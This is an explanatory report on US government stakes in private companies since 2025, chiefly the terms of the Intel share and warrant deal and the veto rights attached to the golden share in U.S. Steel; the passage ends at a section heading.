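# US government equity stakes and golden shares in private firms since 2025

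## The rights a government can hold in a company

Since 2025 the US government has been acquiring shares in private companies, rights to buy shares later, and, in the case of U.S. Steel, a right to veto business decisions. In the past, it usually bought into companies to rescue them. This time there is no financial crisis, and most of the companies make things the government considers important to national security, such as computer chips, rare earth metals and nuclear reactors.

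The percentage of a company that the government owns is a poor guide to its power over that company. In June 2025 the US government received one share of U.S. Steel as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the firm. The share has almost no financial value, but it gives the government considerable say in the company because it lets the President veto plant closures. In August the government agreed to take about a tenth of the shares of the chipmaker Intel, a stake now worth tens of billions of dollars. It has little formal say there because it promised to vote those shares with Intel's board, with limited exceptions.

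### Money, votes, vetoes and information

An equity stake is ownership of part of a company through its shares. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts it with loans and grants, the older tools of industrial policy. A company must repay a loan but keeps a grant, usually with conditions attached. A stake pays the government only if the company does well. In the simplest case, a holder of 10 percent of the shares has a claim on 10 percent of the profits and assets. Few of the recent deals are that simple, because lawyers can divide ownership into four kinds of rights (money, votes, vetoes and information) and grant them separately.

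The government makes money from its shares through dividends, if the company pays any, and by selling the shares. It invested $8.9 billion in Intel. The value of that holding rose to $61 billion before a sell-off cut it to about $41 billion in October 2026, according to 后 (2026), *43项涉股交易、约300亿美元支出，特朗普政府投资回报率如何？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The government can turn that gain into cash only by selling the shares, which requires a market for them. Westinghouse, the nuclear power company, is not listed on any stock exchange, so the government insisted on a right to force a public listing if the company's value passes $30 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests*.

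Votes give shareholders indirect influence over a company. They elect the directors, who appoint the managers, and they vote on a few large matters such as mergers. How much influence a block of votes gives depends on who holds the others. A 10 percent stake carries a lot of weight when thousands of small investors own the rest, but very little when one owner has 60 percent. The government has not settled on a single approach to voting. In the Council on Foreign Relations' reading, the government's options across the deals range from not using its shareholder rights at all, to voting with management, to voting independently. At Intel, it signed a voting agreement, a contract in which a shareholder promises to vote its shares in a certain way. The agreement in effect lets the board direct the government's votes, while the government keeps the financial benefits of its shares.

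A veto, or consent right, bars the company from taking a listed action without the holder's written agreement. The President can refuse to let U.S. Steel move abroad, but that veto does not let him choose which furnace the company rebuilds. In practice, a veto can also give its holder some influence over other decisions, since a company that needs consent on one matter has a reason to be obliging on others.

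Information rights let the holder see accounts, plans or facilities that outsiders cannot. They matter more in a private company than in a listed one, which has to publish its results anyway. They also make a veto more useful, because the holder can only object to plans it knows about.

Each of the four rights can exist without the others. The government gets only money from Nvidia and AMD, which, according to CSIS, hand over part of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for permission to make those sales; no shares change hands. A trustee can vote shares whose profits belong to somebody else. A regulator can have a contractual right to reject a company's choice of director while owning none of its stock. Banks routinely require borrowers to send them accounts every quarter, a requirement that gives them only information.

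### The instruments

Common stock is the ordinary kind of share, with a claim on profits and normally one vote. The government's main holding in Intel is 433.3 million shares of common stock at $20.47 each, a price that Intel (2025) described as a discount to the market. These shares would normally carry full voting power, but the stake is passive because its terms include the voting agreement and give the government no board seat and no governance or information rights.

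Preferred stock carries whatever special rights the company's charter gives it, so two companies' preferred shares can have almost nothing in common. The holder may have the right to be paid before common shareholders, convert the shares into common stock at a set rate, elect its own director, or veto listed decisions. Venture capital funds usually buy preferred stock to get these protections.

A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, sometimes only if a stated event occurs. A filing by Intel (2025) registers a warrant for up to 240,516,150 shares at an initial price of $20.00 each. Exercising it in full would cost the government about $4.8 billion. If Intel traded at $50, the government would gain $30 per share, or about $7.2 billion in all. If Intel traded at $15, the government would have no reason to exercise the warrant. Intel would normally issue new shares to meet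 the warrant, which would reduce other shareholders' percentage stakes. This warrant is conditional, so the government can't gain from it, even at a high share price, unless the condition is met.

Other warrants let the government buy shares for almost nothing. The Department of Defense has a ten-year right to buy a further 3.75 percent of Trilogy Metals, a mining company with projects in Alaska, at one cent a share, so it would gain nearly the full value of the stock by exercising the warrant. Another part of the Trilogy warrant depends on the construction of a road to the mines, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Until the government exercises a warrant, it doesn't own the underlying shares and can't vote them. Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* distinguishes unexercised warrants from shares, which news reports often fail to do.

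A golden share is a single special share that gives its holder a veto over specified decisions, usually with little or no claim on profits. European governments have used them more than the United States has, often to keep some control over state companies they were selling to private investors. The golden share at U.S. Steel is legally a form of preferred stock, and it is the only share in the class that the charter names Class G. According to S&P Global, the steps that need the President's consent include moving the company, reducing its footprint and shifting jobs out of the country. The share also elects one director. Smitson (2026), in *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*, judged that a new Pentagon stake in a tungsten business looks like a golden share too.

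### Why it matters whether a right is in the charter

The same veto can sit in a contract or in the charter, and it is stronger in the charter.

A contract binds the parties that sign it, and an investor who buys shares later is not one of them. If the company breaks the contract, the other party can sue. The usual remedy is money, though a court will sometimes order the company to do what it agreed to. The parties can change the contract if they all agree, and they often do so in private.

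The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a company files with its state. It binds the company, its directors, and all current and future shareholders. Directors who violate it exceed their powers, and a court can undo what they did instead of awarding damages. Changing the charter normally takes a board decision and then a shareholder vote. Delaware, where U.S. Steel is incorporated, also gives a class of shares a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. If the class has only one share, the holder of that share can block such an amendment alone.

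Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed companies to grant shareholders vetoes by contract, so a government can obtain a veto without having it written into the company's charter. But if the contract conflicts with the charter, the charter prevails. A veto in the charter is therefore stronger, but it is public and hard for either the government or the company to revise.

The government's rights in U.S. Steel come from both the company's charter and a contract. In a memorandum on the golden share, Trump names a Commerce Department official to exercise the powers in one section of the charter and appoints a director under another. According to the memorandum, the share itself stems from the national security agreement between the government, U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel.

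### CFIUS and national security agreements

That contract came out of a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of federal agencies that examines foreign acquisitions and investments for national security risks. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) describes the committee's powers under section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. When the committee finds a risk, it can negotiate conditions with the buyer and the target. If the conditions do not remove the risk, the President can suspend or block the deal.

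Companies accept the conditions by signing a national security agreement, also called a mitigation agreement, which is ordinarily only a contract. The American company might agree to keep certain technology in the country, store citizens' data there, or let the government vet its directors. Vetoes and information rights were therefore familiar in CFIUS practice well before 2025, but government shareholdings were not. David Plotinsky, who used to run the Justice Department's side of these reviews, told S&P Global that it "is not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews".

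President Biden prohibited Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025. Trump's order of June 13 kept the prohibition in place unless the companies signed a national security agreement, which Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, describe as the condition for lifting the ban. Under the White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, the companies must also "remain in compliance thereafter". A breach could put the whole purchase back under a presidential ban, and that threat probably does more to secure compliance than the damages a company may owe for breaking an ordinary contract.

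CFIUS gives the government this leverage only when a deal involves a foreign party. The Intel stake did not come through CFIUS. The government's leverage there was grants under the CHIPS Act, which pays companies to make semiconductors in the United States.

### Federal stakes before 2025

The federal government held shares in companies even in the early republic, when it owned minority stakes in the First and Second Banks of the United States. Both banks were controversial. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to renew the Second Bank's charter, which expired in 1836. For about a century afterwards, the government rarely held stakes in private companies. One exception was the Panama Railroad, which it bought in 1903 for the canal.

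The federal government returned to owning shares in companies during the Depression. Congress set up the Reconstruction Finance Corporation to save the banking system, and Harrell notes that by the mid-1930s it owned stakes in about half the banks in the country. It also bought and traded the securities of other businesses, with more freedom than an agency working under ordinary appropriations. The government has not held stakes in nearly as many companies since.

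Later interventions were narrower. When Congress authorized a bailout of the carmaker Chrysler in 1980, the government took warrants, but no shares, as part of its security for the loans. It sold the warrants at a profit in 1983. In 1984 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, took a majority stake in Continental Illinois, then one of the largest US banks, to stop it from failing.

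The financial crisis of 2008 produced the biggest holdings. Under the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which Congress passed that October, the Treasury acquired stakes in banks and carmakers. It came to own about 61 percent of the reorganized General Motors, and by the time it sold its last shares at the end of 2013, it had recovered roughly $10 billion less than it put in. CSIS cites the car rescue as an example of a public investment that offset its own cost. That is hard to reconcile with the General Motors figures, though they don't measure the rescue's effect on employment. The government also received nearly 80 percent of the insurer AIG in return for an emergency loan from the Federal Reserve in September 2008. The relief program did not yet exist, so that stake rested on the Fed's standing emergency powers. The government had sold all of its AIG stake by the end of 2012, at a profit.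 In 2020 and 2021 it took warrants in airlines as part of pandemic aid, and later sold them.

Except in the case of AIG, Congress had mostly authorized the large postwar stakes for an emergency, and the government meant to exit once the emergency was over. The relief program's statute included an expiry date. The stakes acquired since 2025 generally have neither such authorization nor a planned exit, though Congress did give one agency, the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), express power in 2018 to buy minority stakes. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, calls the new holdings bids for control "without an exit strategy". That description fits the golden share, which has no end date, better than it fits Intel, where the government gave up most of the control it could have had. The contrast between rescue and investment is also not always sharp.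 In 2025, Intel was delaying its Ohio plant and planning layoffs, and Harrell thought it plausible that the company could not have met the commitments attached to its grants.

### The size of the portfolio

The most useful count is the tracker that the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, compiles from public sources. On July 30, 2026, *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) put the total at 37 deals worth $27.6 billion. The Department of Commerce had 24 of them, the Department of Defense seven, the DFC six and the Department of Energy two. These add up to 39, presumably because some deals involve more than one agency. By October 29 the total had reached 43 deals worth about $30 billion, according to Bilanz's *So sieht das Aktienportfolio der Trump-Administration aus* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report. Intel accounts for about 30 percent of that value.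 The largest groups by number of deals are raw materials (at least 16), chips (14) and quantum computing (nine).

The government has announced these deals but has not signed all of them. Earlier in July the same tracker, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, listed 30 deals totaling $26.7 billion, 17 of them at Commerce. The seven deals added since then were all at Commerce, and they almost certainly correspond to seven chip and electronics firms, including GlobalFoundries, that had signed only letters of intent. A letter of intent announces a planned deal before the parties have agreed on final terms, and The Daily Wire's *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies* reported at the time that further negotiation was needed. Commerce announced a preliminary agreement with xLight, which makes lasers for chip production, in December 2025 and did not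 complete the deal until June 2026.

Other tallies differ because they use different criteria. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the policy, counts companies instead of deals, includes pending ones, and leaves out the DFC's investments on the ground that Congress expressly authorized them. It counted 34 at the start of October. Klaassen was drawing on Cato's count when she wrote in November that the government "now owns equity stakes in 40 companies". "Owns" is too strong, because the count includes unfinished deals and unexercised warrants.

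The list may soon include a much larger company, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Trump has mused in public about a stake in it, and *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that senior White House officials think his remarks "should be taken seriously". As of December 2, 2026, the government had announced no such deal.

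## A stake with few control rights: Intel

Intel is the largest of the government's new holdings and one of the easiest to examine, because the company published the whole contract. Intel attached it to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a report that listed American companies file after important events. The agreement, between Intel and the Department of Commerce, is dated August 22, 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed for the government, and chief executive Lip-Bu Tan signed for Intel. Trump also signed, two weeks after demanding Tan's resignation.

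### What Commerce paid and what it received

The $8.87 billion came from awards the government had already made to Intel under the CHIPS Act but had not yet paid. The rest of a grant for building factories made up $5.695 billion. The other $3.175 billion was for Secure Enclave, a program under which Intel makes advanced chips for defense and intelligence agencies. Lawyers disagree about whether the CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Department take shares in return for such awards, but Intel agreed to issue shares in return for both.

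| Money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory grant | $5,695,000,000 | 274,583,000 | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave | $3,174,800,000 | 158,740,000 | $20.00 |
| Total | $8,869,800,000 | 433,323,000 | $20.47 |

The $20.47 that Intel announced is therefore an average of two prices. The shares closed at $24.80 that day, so Commerce got a discount of about 17 percent and a paper profit of $1.9 billion. News reports often put the government's outlay at $11.1 billion, which includes about $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received and for which it issued no shares.

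The deal can be compared with the original grants as well as with the market price. Under those grants, Commerce would have paid Intel the same money and received no shares, so by this comparison the whole stake was a gain for the government and a loss for Intel's existing shareholders. But Intel might well have missed the grants' milestones, and cash in August 2025 was worth more to it than cash promised on completion of factories it was delaying.

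Commerce paid the $5.695 billion in full when the deal closed on August 27, and Intel handed over the first 274,583,000 shares. The other 158,740,000 went into escrow, which here means that Intel created the shares but keeps them in its own name until Commerce has paid for them. Intel releases one share for every $20 of each Secure Enclave payment it receives. Until Intel releases the shares, Commerce cannot vote or sell them and has no claim to their dividends.

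The payments have come slowly. In its accounts for the second quarter of 2026, Intel reported that 143 million shares were still in escrow on June 27, so Commerce held about 290 million shares outright, or just under 6 percent of the company. The familiar figure of 9.9 percent counts all 433.3 million shares as a proportion of what Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) calls fully diluted shares, which include shares a company may have to issue later. Intel has since issued hundreds of millions of shares to other investors, so Commerce will own only a little over 8 percent even if it receives everything in escrow. The peak value of $61 billion also counts all 433.3 million shares, including those the government had not yet received.

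Commerce may never pay some of the Secure Enclave money. When the payment period ends, Intel must give Commerce half of the shares left in escrow free and cancel the other half, whatever the reason for the shortfall. If Commerce paid only half of the $3.175 billion, it would get 79.37 million shares for that payment and another 39.685 million free, and Intel would cancel the last 39.685 million. Commerce would then own 393.6 million shares, for which it would have paid $7.28 billion in total, or an average of $18.50 each. If it paid nothing for Secure Enclave, the average would be $16.09.

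This rule can reward Commerce for not paying. Commerce gets a whole share if it pays $20, but it still gets half a share if it doesn't, so paying is the better choice financially only if a share is worth more than $40. At the price on the day of signing, Commerce would have been $4.80 ahead for each share it paid for and $12.40 ahead for each one it didn't. Intel now trades well above $40, so paying is now the better choice. Commerce presumably wants the chips in any case, and it agreed to pay on the program's terms, but Intel still took on the risk of losing both the money and half the shares, even if the government caused the shortfall.

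### Votes that go to the board

When the deal came out, people misstated how much control the shares gave the government. Value the Markets' *Trump turns $11.1B in US government funds into a 10% stake* understated it by calling the shares "non-voting stock", and Trump overstated it when he posted that the United States "fully owns and controls 10% of INTEL".

They are ordinary common stock with one vote each. Commerce gave up the freedom to decide how to cast those votes. At every shareholder meeting it must have its shares counted as present, vote for each candidate and proposal that the board recommends, and vote against everything else. It also may not support a campaign for shareholders to act in writing, without a meeting, unless the board recommends it. Commerce may vote as it wishes only on a proposal that would:

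- have Intel or a subsidiary break the share agreement or the warrant;
- end Intel's relationship with the federal government, or seriously harm it;
- seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the agreement or the warrant.

In addition, Commerce never has to vote in a way that would break the law.

Commerce's shares count as votes for the board's position, whereas non-voting shares would not be counted. Intel (2026) reported that holders of 3.97 billion shares took part in its annual meeting on May 13, 2026, in person or by proxy. Commerce held roughly 280 million of those shares, or 7 percent. If the board opposes a proposal that needs a majority of the shares present, the proposal's supporters must now win almost 54 percent of the votes that Commerce does not hold. Intel had warned in its August filing that the voting agreement would reduce other shareholders' influence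 over the choice of directors.

Quartr's *Intel (INTC) Proxy filing summary* (2026) lists three shareholder proposals for that meeting, on Intel's exposure to China, on human rights, and on separating the roles of chair and chief executive. None seems to fall under the exceptions. Although the Commerce Department administers US controls on exports of advanced chips to China, it had to follow the recommendation of Intel's directors on the China proposal.

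Commerce has no board seat and almost no contractual right to information. It can request the reports and documents it needs to sell its shares under securities rules, but Intel publishes most of these anyway. Like any shareholder, it can also inspect certain company records for a proper purpose under Delaware law. An investor privately negotiating a $9 billion stake would normally ask for more.

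### How Commerce can sell

Commerce had to keep the shares and the warrant for a year. Since August 27, 2026, it has been free to sell them, except for the shares still in escrow. It must sell through offerings to a broad range of buyers, which can include government auctions, so it cannot sell the whole block privately to one company. Intel has to help with at most two underwritten offerings in any twelve months, and each must cover at least 15 percent of the shares in the deal, including those under the warrant, or about 101 million shares. Intel can postpone an offering for up to 45 days at a time if its board thinks the timing would seriously harm the company.

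The voting agreement binds Commerce but not buyers of its shares, so a sale would return the votes to ordinary investors. Those buyers would have less legal protection than usual. Intel's *Prospectus Supplement* (2025) warns that because the seller is a federal agency, courts would probably reject a claim that the agency had misled them. The agreement also provides for Commerce to borrow against its shares, so it could raise cash without selling them.

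### Conditions that Intel no longer has to meet

Commerce gave up a good deal of control to become a shareholder. Its grant agreement of November 2024 let it withhold payments if Intel missed milestones in its factory projects. The agreement also entitled Commerce to part of the cash each project generated above a set threshold and required Intel to follow certain workforce policies. Intel reported in its *Form 8-K* (2025) for the closing that Commerce had agreed to drop all these terms except workforce rules required by law. In return, Intel certified that it had spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs.

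The surviving conditions limit how Intel can use the money and transfer technology abroad. Intel may not spend the awards on dividends, share buybacks or facilities outside the United States. It may not sell control of the company to a "foreign entity of concern", a CHIPS Act category that covers companies tied to certain rival governments, including China's. It also faces limits on expanding chip production in certain countries and on joint research and licensing with certain foreign organizations. If Intel breaks these rules, Commerce may be able to demand some or all of the money back.

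The government therefore had more say over Intel's factories when it was only a grant-maker, because Commerce could withhold billions of dollars if Intel did not build them. Commerce has now paid the factory grant, and the share agreement does not oblige Intel to finish the plant in Ohio or any other. In exchange, Commerce got shares in the whole company, which have proved very profitable. This was a good trade if the aim was a financial return. If Commerce wanted more factories, it gave up its most direct tool, although that tool was of little use if Intel was going to miss the milestones anyway.

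### The warrant on the factories

Commerce did keep one way to influence what happens to the factories. They belong to Intel's foundry division, which makes chips mostly for Intel's own product divisions. In the second quarter of 2026 the foundry division had an operating loss of $2.1 billion on revenue of $5.8 billion, of which $293 million came from outside customers. A board under pressure from investors could easily decide to sell the division.

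The warrant is meant to discourage Intel from giving up control of its foundry business. It covers 240,516,150 shares at $20 each, and Commerce can exercise it only if Intel ceases to own at least 51 percent of that business, directly or indirectly. Intel can still reorganize internally, for instance by moving the factories into a subsidiary it owns, or sell a large minority interest without making the warrant exercisable. It has already sold a minority interest on a smaller scale in Arizona, where an outside investor owns 49 percent of the company that holds two new factories.

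On paper, Commerce would pay $4.8 billion to exercise the warrant in full. In practice it would pay nothing, because Intel settles only the difference between the market price and $20. Intel chooses whether to hand over that difference in cash or in new shares of the same value. The cost to Intel's other shareholders is therefore:

(share price − $20) × 240.5 million

Intel's stock traded at $59.68 on the morning of December 2, 2026 (Moadel, *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High*, 2026). At that price the difference is $39.68 a share, or about $9.5 billion in total, which Intel could pay in cash or by issuing about 160 million new shares. The total has varied widely with the stock price, which closed at a record $140.94 on June 22, 2026 (Morningstar, *Intel Down Over 28%, on Track for Record Percent Decrease*, 2026).

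| Intel share price | Cost of the warrant | New shares, if Intel pays in shares | Cost as a share of Intel's market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 or less | nothing | none | 0% |
| $24.80 (August 22, 2025) | $1.2 billion | 47 million | 0.9% |
| $59.68 (December 2, 2026) | $9.5 billion | 160 million | 3.2% |
| $140.94 (June 22, 2026) | $29.1 billion | 206 million | 4.1% |

The last column uses Intel's March 2026 count of 5.02 billion shares for every row, so that only the price varies. Each extra dollar on the share price adds about $240 million to the cost of giving up the foundry. Because the $20 exercise price is fixed, this deterrent also grows as a percentage of Intel's market value when the stock rises. It cannot exceed about 4.8 percent of that value, because the warrant covers shares equal to 4.8 percent of the existing total.

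A deterrent of this size would matter in a close decision but would not stop a board determined to sell. At the December price, the cost equals roughly fourteen months of the foundry's losses at their second-quarter rate. If a buyer offered $15 billion more than the factories were worth to Intel, shareholders would still gain substantially after paying Commerce.

The warrant also gives Intel the least incentive to keep its factories when it is most likely to consider selling them, which is when business is bad and the share price is low. At $20 a share or below, the warrant costs Intel nothing. Even when the parties signed the agreement, the penalty for an immediate sale would have been only $1.2 billion. The warrant expires in August 2030, so the board could wait until then and sell without penalty. Intel told investors in the summer of 2026 that it did not expect the warrant to become exercisable.

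### Two tests of "passive"

Intel described the government's ownership as passive. Two hypothetical cases show how well the word fits.

Suppose first that an investor asks shareholders to vote for leaving the Secure Enclave program and ending Intel's other ties to the federal government. If the board opposes the proposal, Commerce votes with the board against it. If the board supports it, Commerce can use the second exception to vote against the board. But Commerce has only about 7 percent of the votes at a typical meeting, enough to change the result only if the other votes are nearly evenly divided. The board might not need a shareholder vote at all, since directors normally decide which contracts a company enters and leaves.

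The exception's vague wording could make it matter more. It covers votes that would "otherwise materially and adversely impact" Intel's relationship with the government. Commerce might argue that this includes a merger with a foreign company, or even the election of directors who want to limit the government's involvement. The contract does not name anyone to settle such a dispute before a vote. Commerce would vote as it saw fit, and Intel would have to challenge the vote in a federal court in Washington.

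If Intel decided to spin off its factories, it would put them into a subsidiary and give the subsidiary's shares to Intel's own shareholders. A Delaware board can normally do this without a shareholder vote, because the distribution is legally a dividend. Without a vote, the voting agreement and its exceptions would be irrelevant. Creating the subsidiary would not trigger the warrant, but distributing more than 49 percent of it would.

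A formula in the warrant stops Intel from escaping most of the cost by giving the factories to its shareholders. Giving them away would lower Intel's share price, which would otherwise make the warrant less valuable. If Intel distributes assets to its shareholders, the exercise price falls in the same proportion as the value of an Intel share, and the number of shares under the warrant rises to match.

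If Intel's share price is $60 and the factories account for $15 of that, the warrant is worth $40 on each of 240.5 million shares before the spin-off, or $9.6 billion. Afterwards, an Intel share is worth $45, three-quarters of what it was. The exercise price falls by the same proportion, from $20 to $15, and the number of shares rises to 320.7 million. The warrant is then worth $30 on each share, again $9.6 billion, so Intel cannot reduce what it owes by moving value out of the company before the warrant is exercised.

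Commerce would also receive shares in the new factory company, like any other Intel shareholder, but not for the Intel shares still in escrow. The voting agreement applies to the Intel shares that Commerce received under the deal and any it gets from the warrant, so as worded it would not apply to shares in the factory company. Commerce could end up with just under 6 percent of that company and be free to vote those shares as it liked. Intel would probably try to get Commerce to give up that freedom before any spin-off.

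"Passive" is therefore a fair description of how Commerce votes in ordinary times, but not of its position if Intel wants to part with its factories. Commerce could not veto that move, but Intel would have to pay to go ahead. The word also doesn't cover officials' attempts, outside the agreement, to find customers for the factories.

### The risks Intel disclosed

Companies must warn investors about anything that could seriously harm the business, and their lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. The list in Intel's August filing deserves more attention than most, partly because Intel was publicly welcoming the deal.

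Intel warned that Congress, the courts or a later administration could decide that the deal was unauthorized and try to undo it. Only Commerce had made commitments, so no other federal agency had promised to support the deal or refrain from challenging it. Intel added that enforcing a contract against the government is uncertain, because the government has legal defenses that a private company lacks.

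Commerce can also change the agreement without Intel's consent, but only as far as needed to comply with new federal statutes. If Congress passed a law requiring Commerce to vote its shares independently, Commerce could rewrite the voting agreement to match, and Intel would lose its protection against an activist government shareholder. Even without a change to the agreement, Commerce never has to cast a vote that would break the law.

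Intel also warned shareholders that the new stock diluted their holdings and that the warrant could dilute them further. The company lost future grants that would have reduced its operating costs. It said that other governments that had promised it grants might now ask for shares too, or refuse to give it more.

The accounting risk has materialized most visibly. In August 2025, Intel said it was still working out how to account for the deal. When it published its third-quarter results, it said it might revise them after consulting the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. The difficulty lies largely in the escrowed shares, which Intel must hand over for $20 each, or in some cases for nothing, however much they are worth by then. As the stock rose, that obligation grew from $2.7 billion at the end of 2025 to $15.6 billion at the end of June 2026.

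In the second quarter alone, Intel recorded a loss of $12.5 billion because a rise in its stock price increased the value of the escrowed shares. That was larger than its entire net loss for the quarter, $11.0 billion. Intel's operations made a profit of $1.8 billion, so the net loss was a poor guide to how the business was doing. The charge did not take any cash out of the company, and a fall in the stock should partly reverse it.

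The remaining risks are harder to measure. Intel, which made 76 percent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, warned that having the US government as a major shareholder could expose it to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions, and could draw unfavorable reactions from customers, employees and investors. The stock's rise suggests that investors were not much deterred, but it also reflects strong demand for chips, so the effect of the government's stake is unclear.

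Intel also warned that companies might hesitate to make a major deal with it, citing both the government's shares and its "substantial additional powers" over the laws and regulations that affect Intel. This is probably the most important warning for judging the government's influence. Whatever the voting agreement provides, a potential buyer or partner would want to know whether Washington approved, and might drop the idea without making an offer. Outsiders could not count the deals Intel lost this way.

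### Later deals with chip and quantum companies

Commerce later asked other technology companies for shares in return for federal support. Its deal with the laser company xLight, for up to $150 million, has been binding since June 2026.

Commerce asked Intel for shares after it had already promised the company grants. The xLight deal included shares from the start, which avoids Intel's complaint about losing money it was already due. xLight is also privately held, so its shares have no public market price and outsiders cannot easily tell whether Commerce got a discount.

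In May 2026 Commerce extended the policy to quantum computing, which is still largely at the research stage, with nine deals. Letters of intent with GlobalFoundries, which makes chips for other companies, and six other chip and electronics firms followed that summer. None of the seven letters was binding when Commerce announced it.

The final contracts will determine whether these companies get a voting agreement like Intel's, and whether any warrant penalizes the sale of a factory or only lets Commerce buy more shares cheaply.

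## A veto without ownership: the golden share in U.S. Steel

The government's position at U.S. Steel is almost the reverse of its position at Intel. It paid nothing for its golden share and cannot earn anything from it, but the company needs the government's written consent before it closes a steelworks, delays a promised investment or sells steel far below the market price.

These rights came out of Nippon Steel's takeover of U.S. Steel. In December 2023 Nippon, Japan's largest steelmaker, offered $55 a share, 40 percent above the market price. The American steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs had offered $35 that August. U.S. Steel's shareholders approved the sale to Nippon in April 2024, but the United Steelworkers union opposed it, as did Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. According to *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), an unsigned comment in the Harvard Law Review, CFIUS concluded that the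 purchase threatened national security but could not agree on a remedy. It left the decision to Biden, who prohibited the deal on January 3, 2025.

Biden's order included a standard sentence reserving the President's power to issue further orders. The companies sued, while Japan's prime minister and Republicans in Congress lobbied Trump. In April 2025 Trump relied on the reservation to order a new review. Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025), in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, note that no earlier President had reopened a CFIUS case closed by a predecessor. Trump's own order of June 13 includes the same reservation, so a later President could reopen the case again. The $14.2 billion sale closed on June 18.

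Trump's condition was the national security agreement. The CFIUS statute keeps its full text confidential, but the companies summarized it in a press release. Nippon promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028, keep US citizens in most board seats and key management jobs, and not interfere when U.S. Steel seeks tariffs on imports. The most precise public source is the amended charter that U.S. Steel filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission that month.

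### One share and ten vetoes

Nobody can sell or transfer the single Class G share, according to press reports cited by the law firm Cravath. A Nippon subsidiary owns all the common stock, which stopped trading on the New York Stock Exchange in June 2025. If a veto costs U.S. Steel money, Nippon bears the loss, whereas at Intel thousands of outside investors would share a similar loss.

The share itself carries the right to elect a director, but the June 2025 charter sets out the vetoes separately in Article VI, which does not mention the share. Plotinsky, the former Justice Department official, told S&P Global that he took the share to "just be the hook to get the director". People commonly use "golden share" to cover both the director and the vetoes.

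Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the ten clauses of Article VI. U.S. Steel needs consent to do any of the following:

| Action | Consent needed until | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Change the charter | No end date | Changes that the national security agreement provides for |
| Change the company's name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, or reincorporate outside the United States | No end date | None |
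| Reduce, waive or delay a promised investment | No end date | The promise depends on prompt permits |
| Close, idle or sell a plant | June 18, 2027 for Granite City, Illinois; June 18, 2035 for all others | Temporary idling; events outside the company's control |
| Depart from what Treasury and Commerce recommend on trade cases | No end date | None |
| Make a material purchase of a US business that competes with U.S. Steel or its suppliers | No end date | None |
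| Sell steel at an average spot price below 85 percent of a market index | No end date | None |
| Take direct financial help from the Japanese government | No end date | Export-bank financing on commercial terms; research in Japan |
| Cut employees' base salary | June 18, 2030 | None |
| Materially change where it gets steel and raw materials in the United States | No end date | Changes meant to benefit the company, its operations or its customers |

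The golden share is perpetual, as officials and lawyers often say, and so are eight of its ten clauses. But the veto over plants, which matters most to workers, expires in 2035. The investment clause will matter little once Nippon has made the investments. The sourcing clause is weaker than it looks, because a company can describe almost any change of supplier as a benefit to itself or its customers.

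Some accounts add vetoes to the list. Techdirt describes a veto over executive pay, but the clause only prevents cuts in base salary, so it can't be used to block a raise or a bonus. The companies' press release and a social media post by Lutnick mention a veto on moving production or jobs abroad, which none of the ten clauses states directly. That right may be in the unpublished agreement, or the two statements may paraphrase the clauses on plants and sourcing.

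The union feared that Nippon would shift production from its members' mills in Pennsylvania to nonunion plants in Arkansas, and complained that the golden share would not prevent this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations*. U.S. Steel could send more of its orders to Arkansas without anyone's approval as long as it kept the Pennsylvania mills open and made the promised investments.

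### How the pricing clause works

The pricing clause applies to spot sales, meaning sales at the current price rather than under a long-term contract. U.S. Steel needs consent if its average spot price over any six consecutive months is below 85 percent of the average of a published Midwest steel price index over the same months.

If the index averages $900 a ton, the limit is 0.85 × $900 = $765. U.S. Steel can still go below $765 for a while, because only the six-month average counts. It could charge $690 in one month if it charged $780 in the other five:

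(5 × $780 + $690) ÷ 6 = $765

U.S. Steel would need consent to charge $689 in the cheap month. The limit also moves with the market, so if a recession pushed the index down to $600, the company could charge $510 without consent. The clause therefore lets steel get cheaper but stops U.S. Steel from undercutting its competitors by much more than 15 percent for long.

In practice it restricts a minority of sales. In 2024, spot sales were 24 percent of the total in U.S. Steel's flat-rolled division and 44 percent in its mini mills. Ali Oktay, an analyst at S&P Global, thought the company's contracts already made deep discounts unlikely, since many have fixed prices and others follow an index.

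The clause is still odd for a national security measure. It presumably guards against Nippon using its resources to take market share from American steelmakers. Those steelmakers, above all Cleveland-Cliffs and Nucor, benefit directly. The clause doesn't protect carmakers and builders, who would gain from a price war, because it sets no upper limit on what U.S. Steel may charge.

### Trump by name, then two departments

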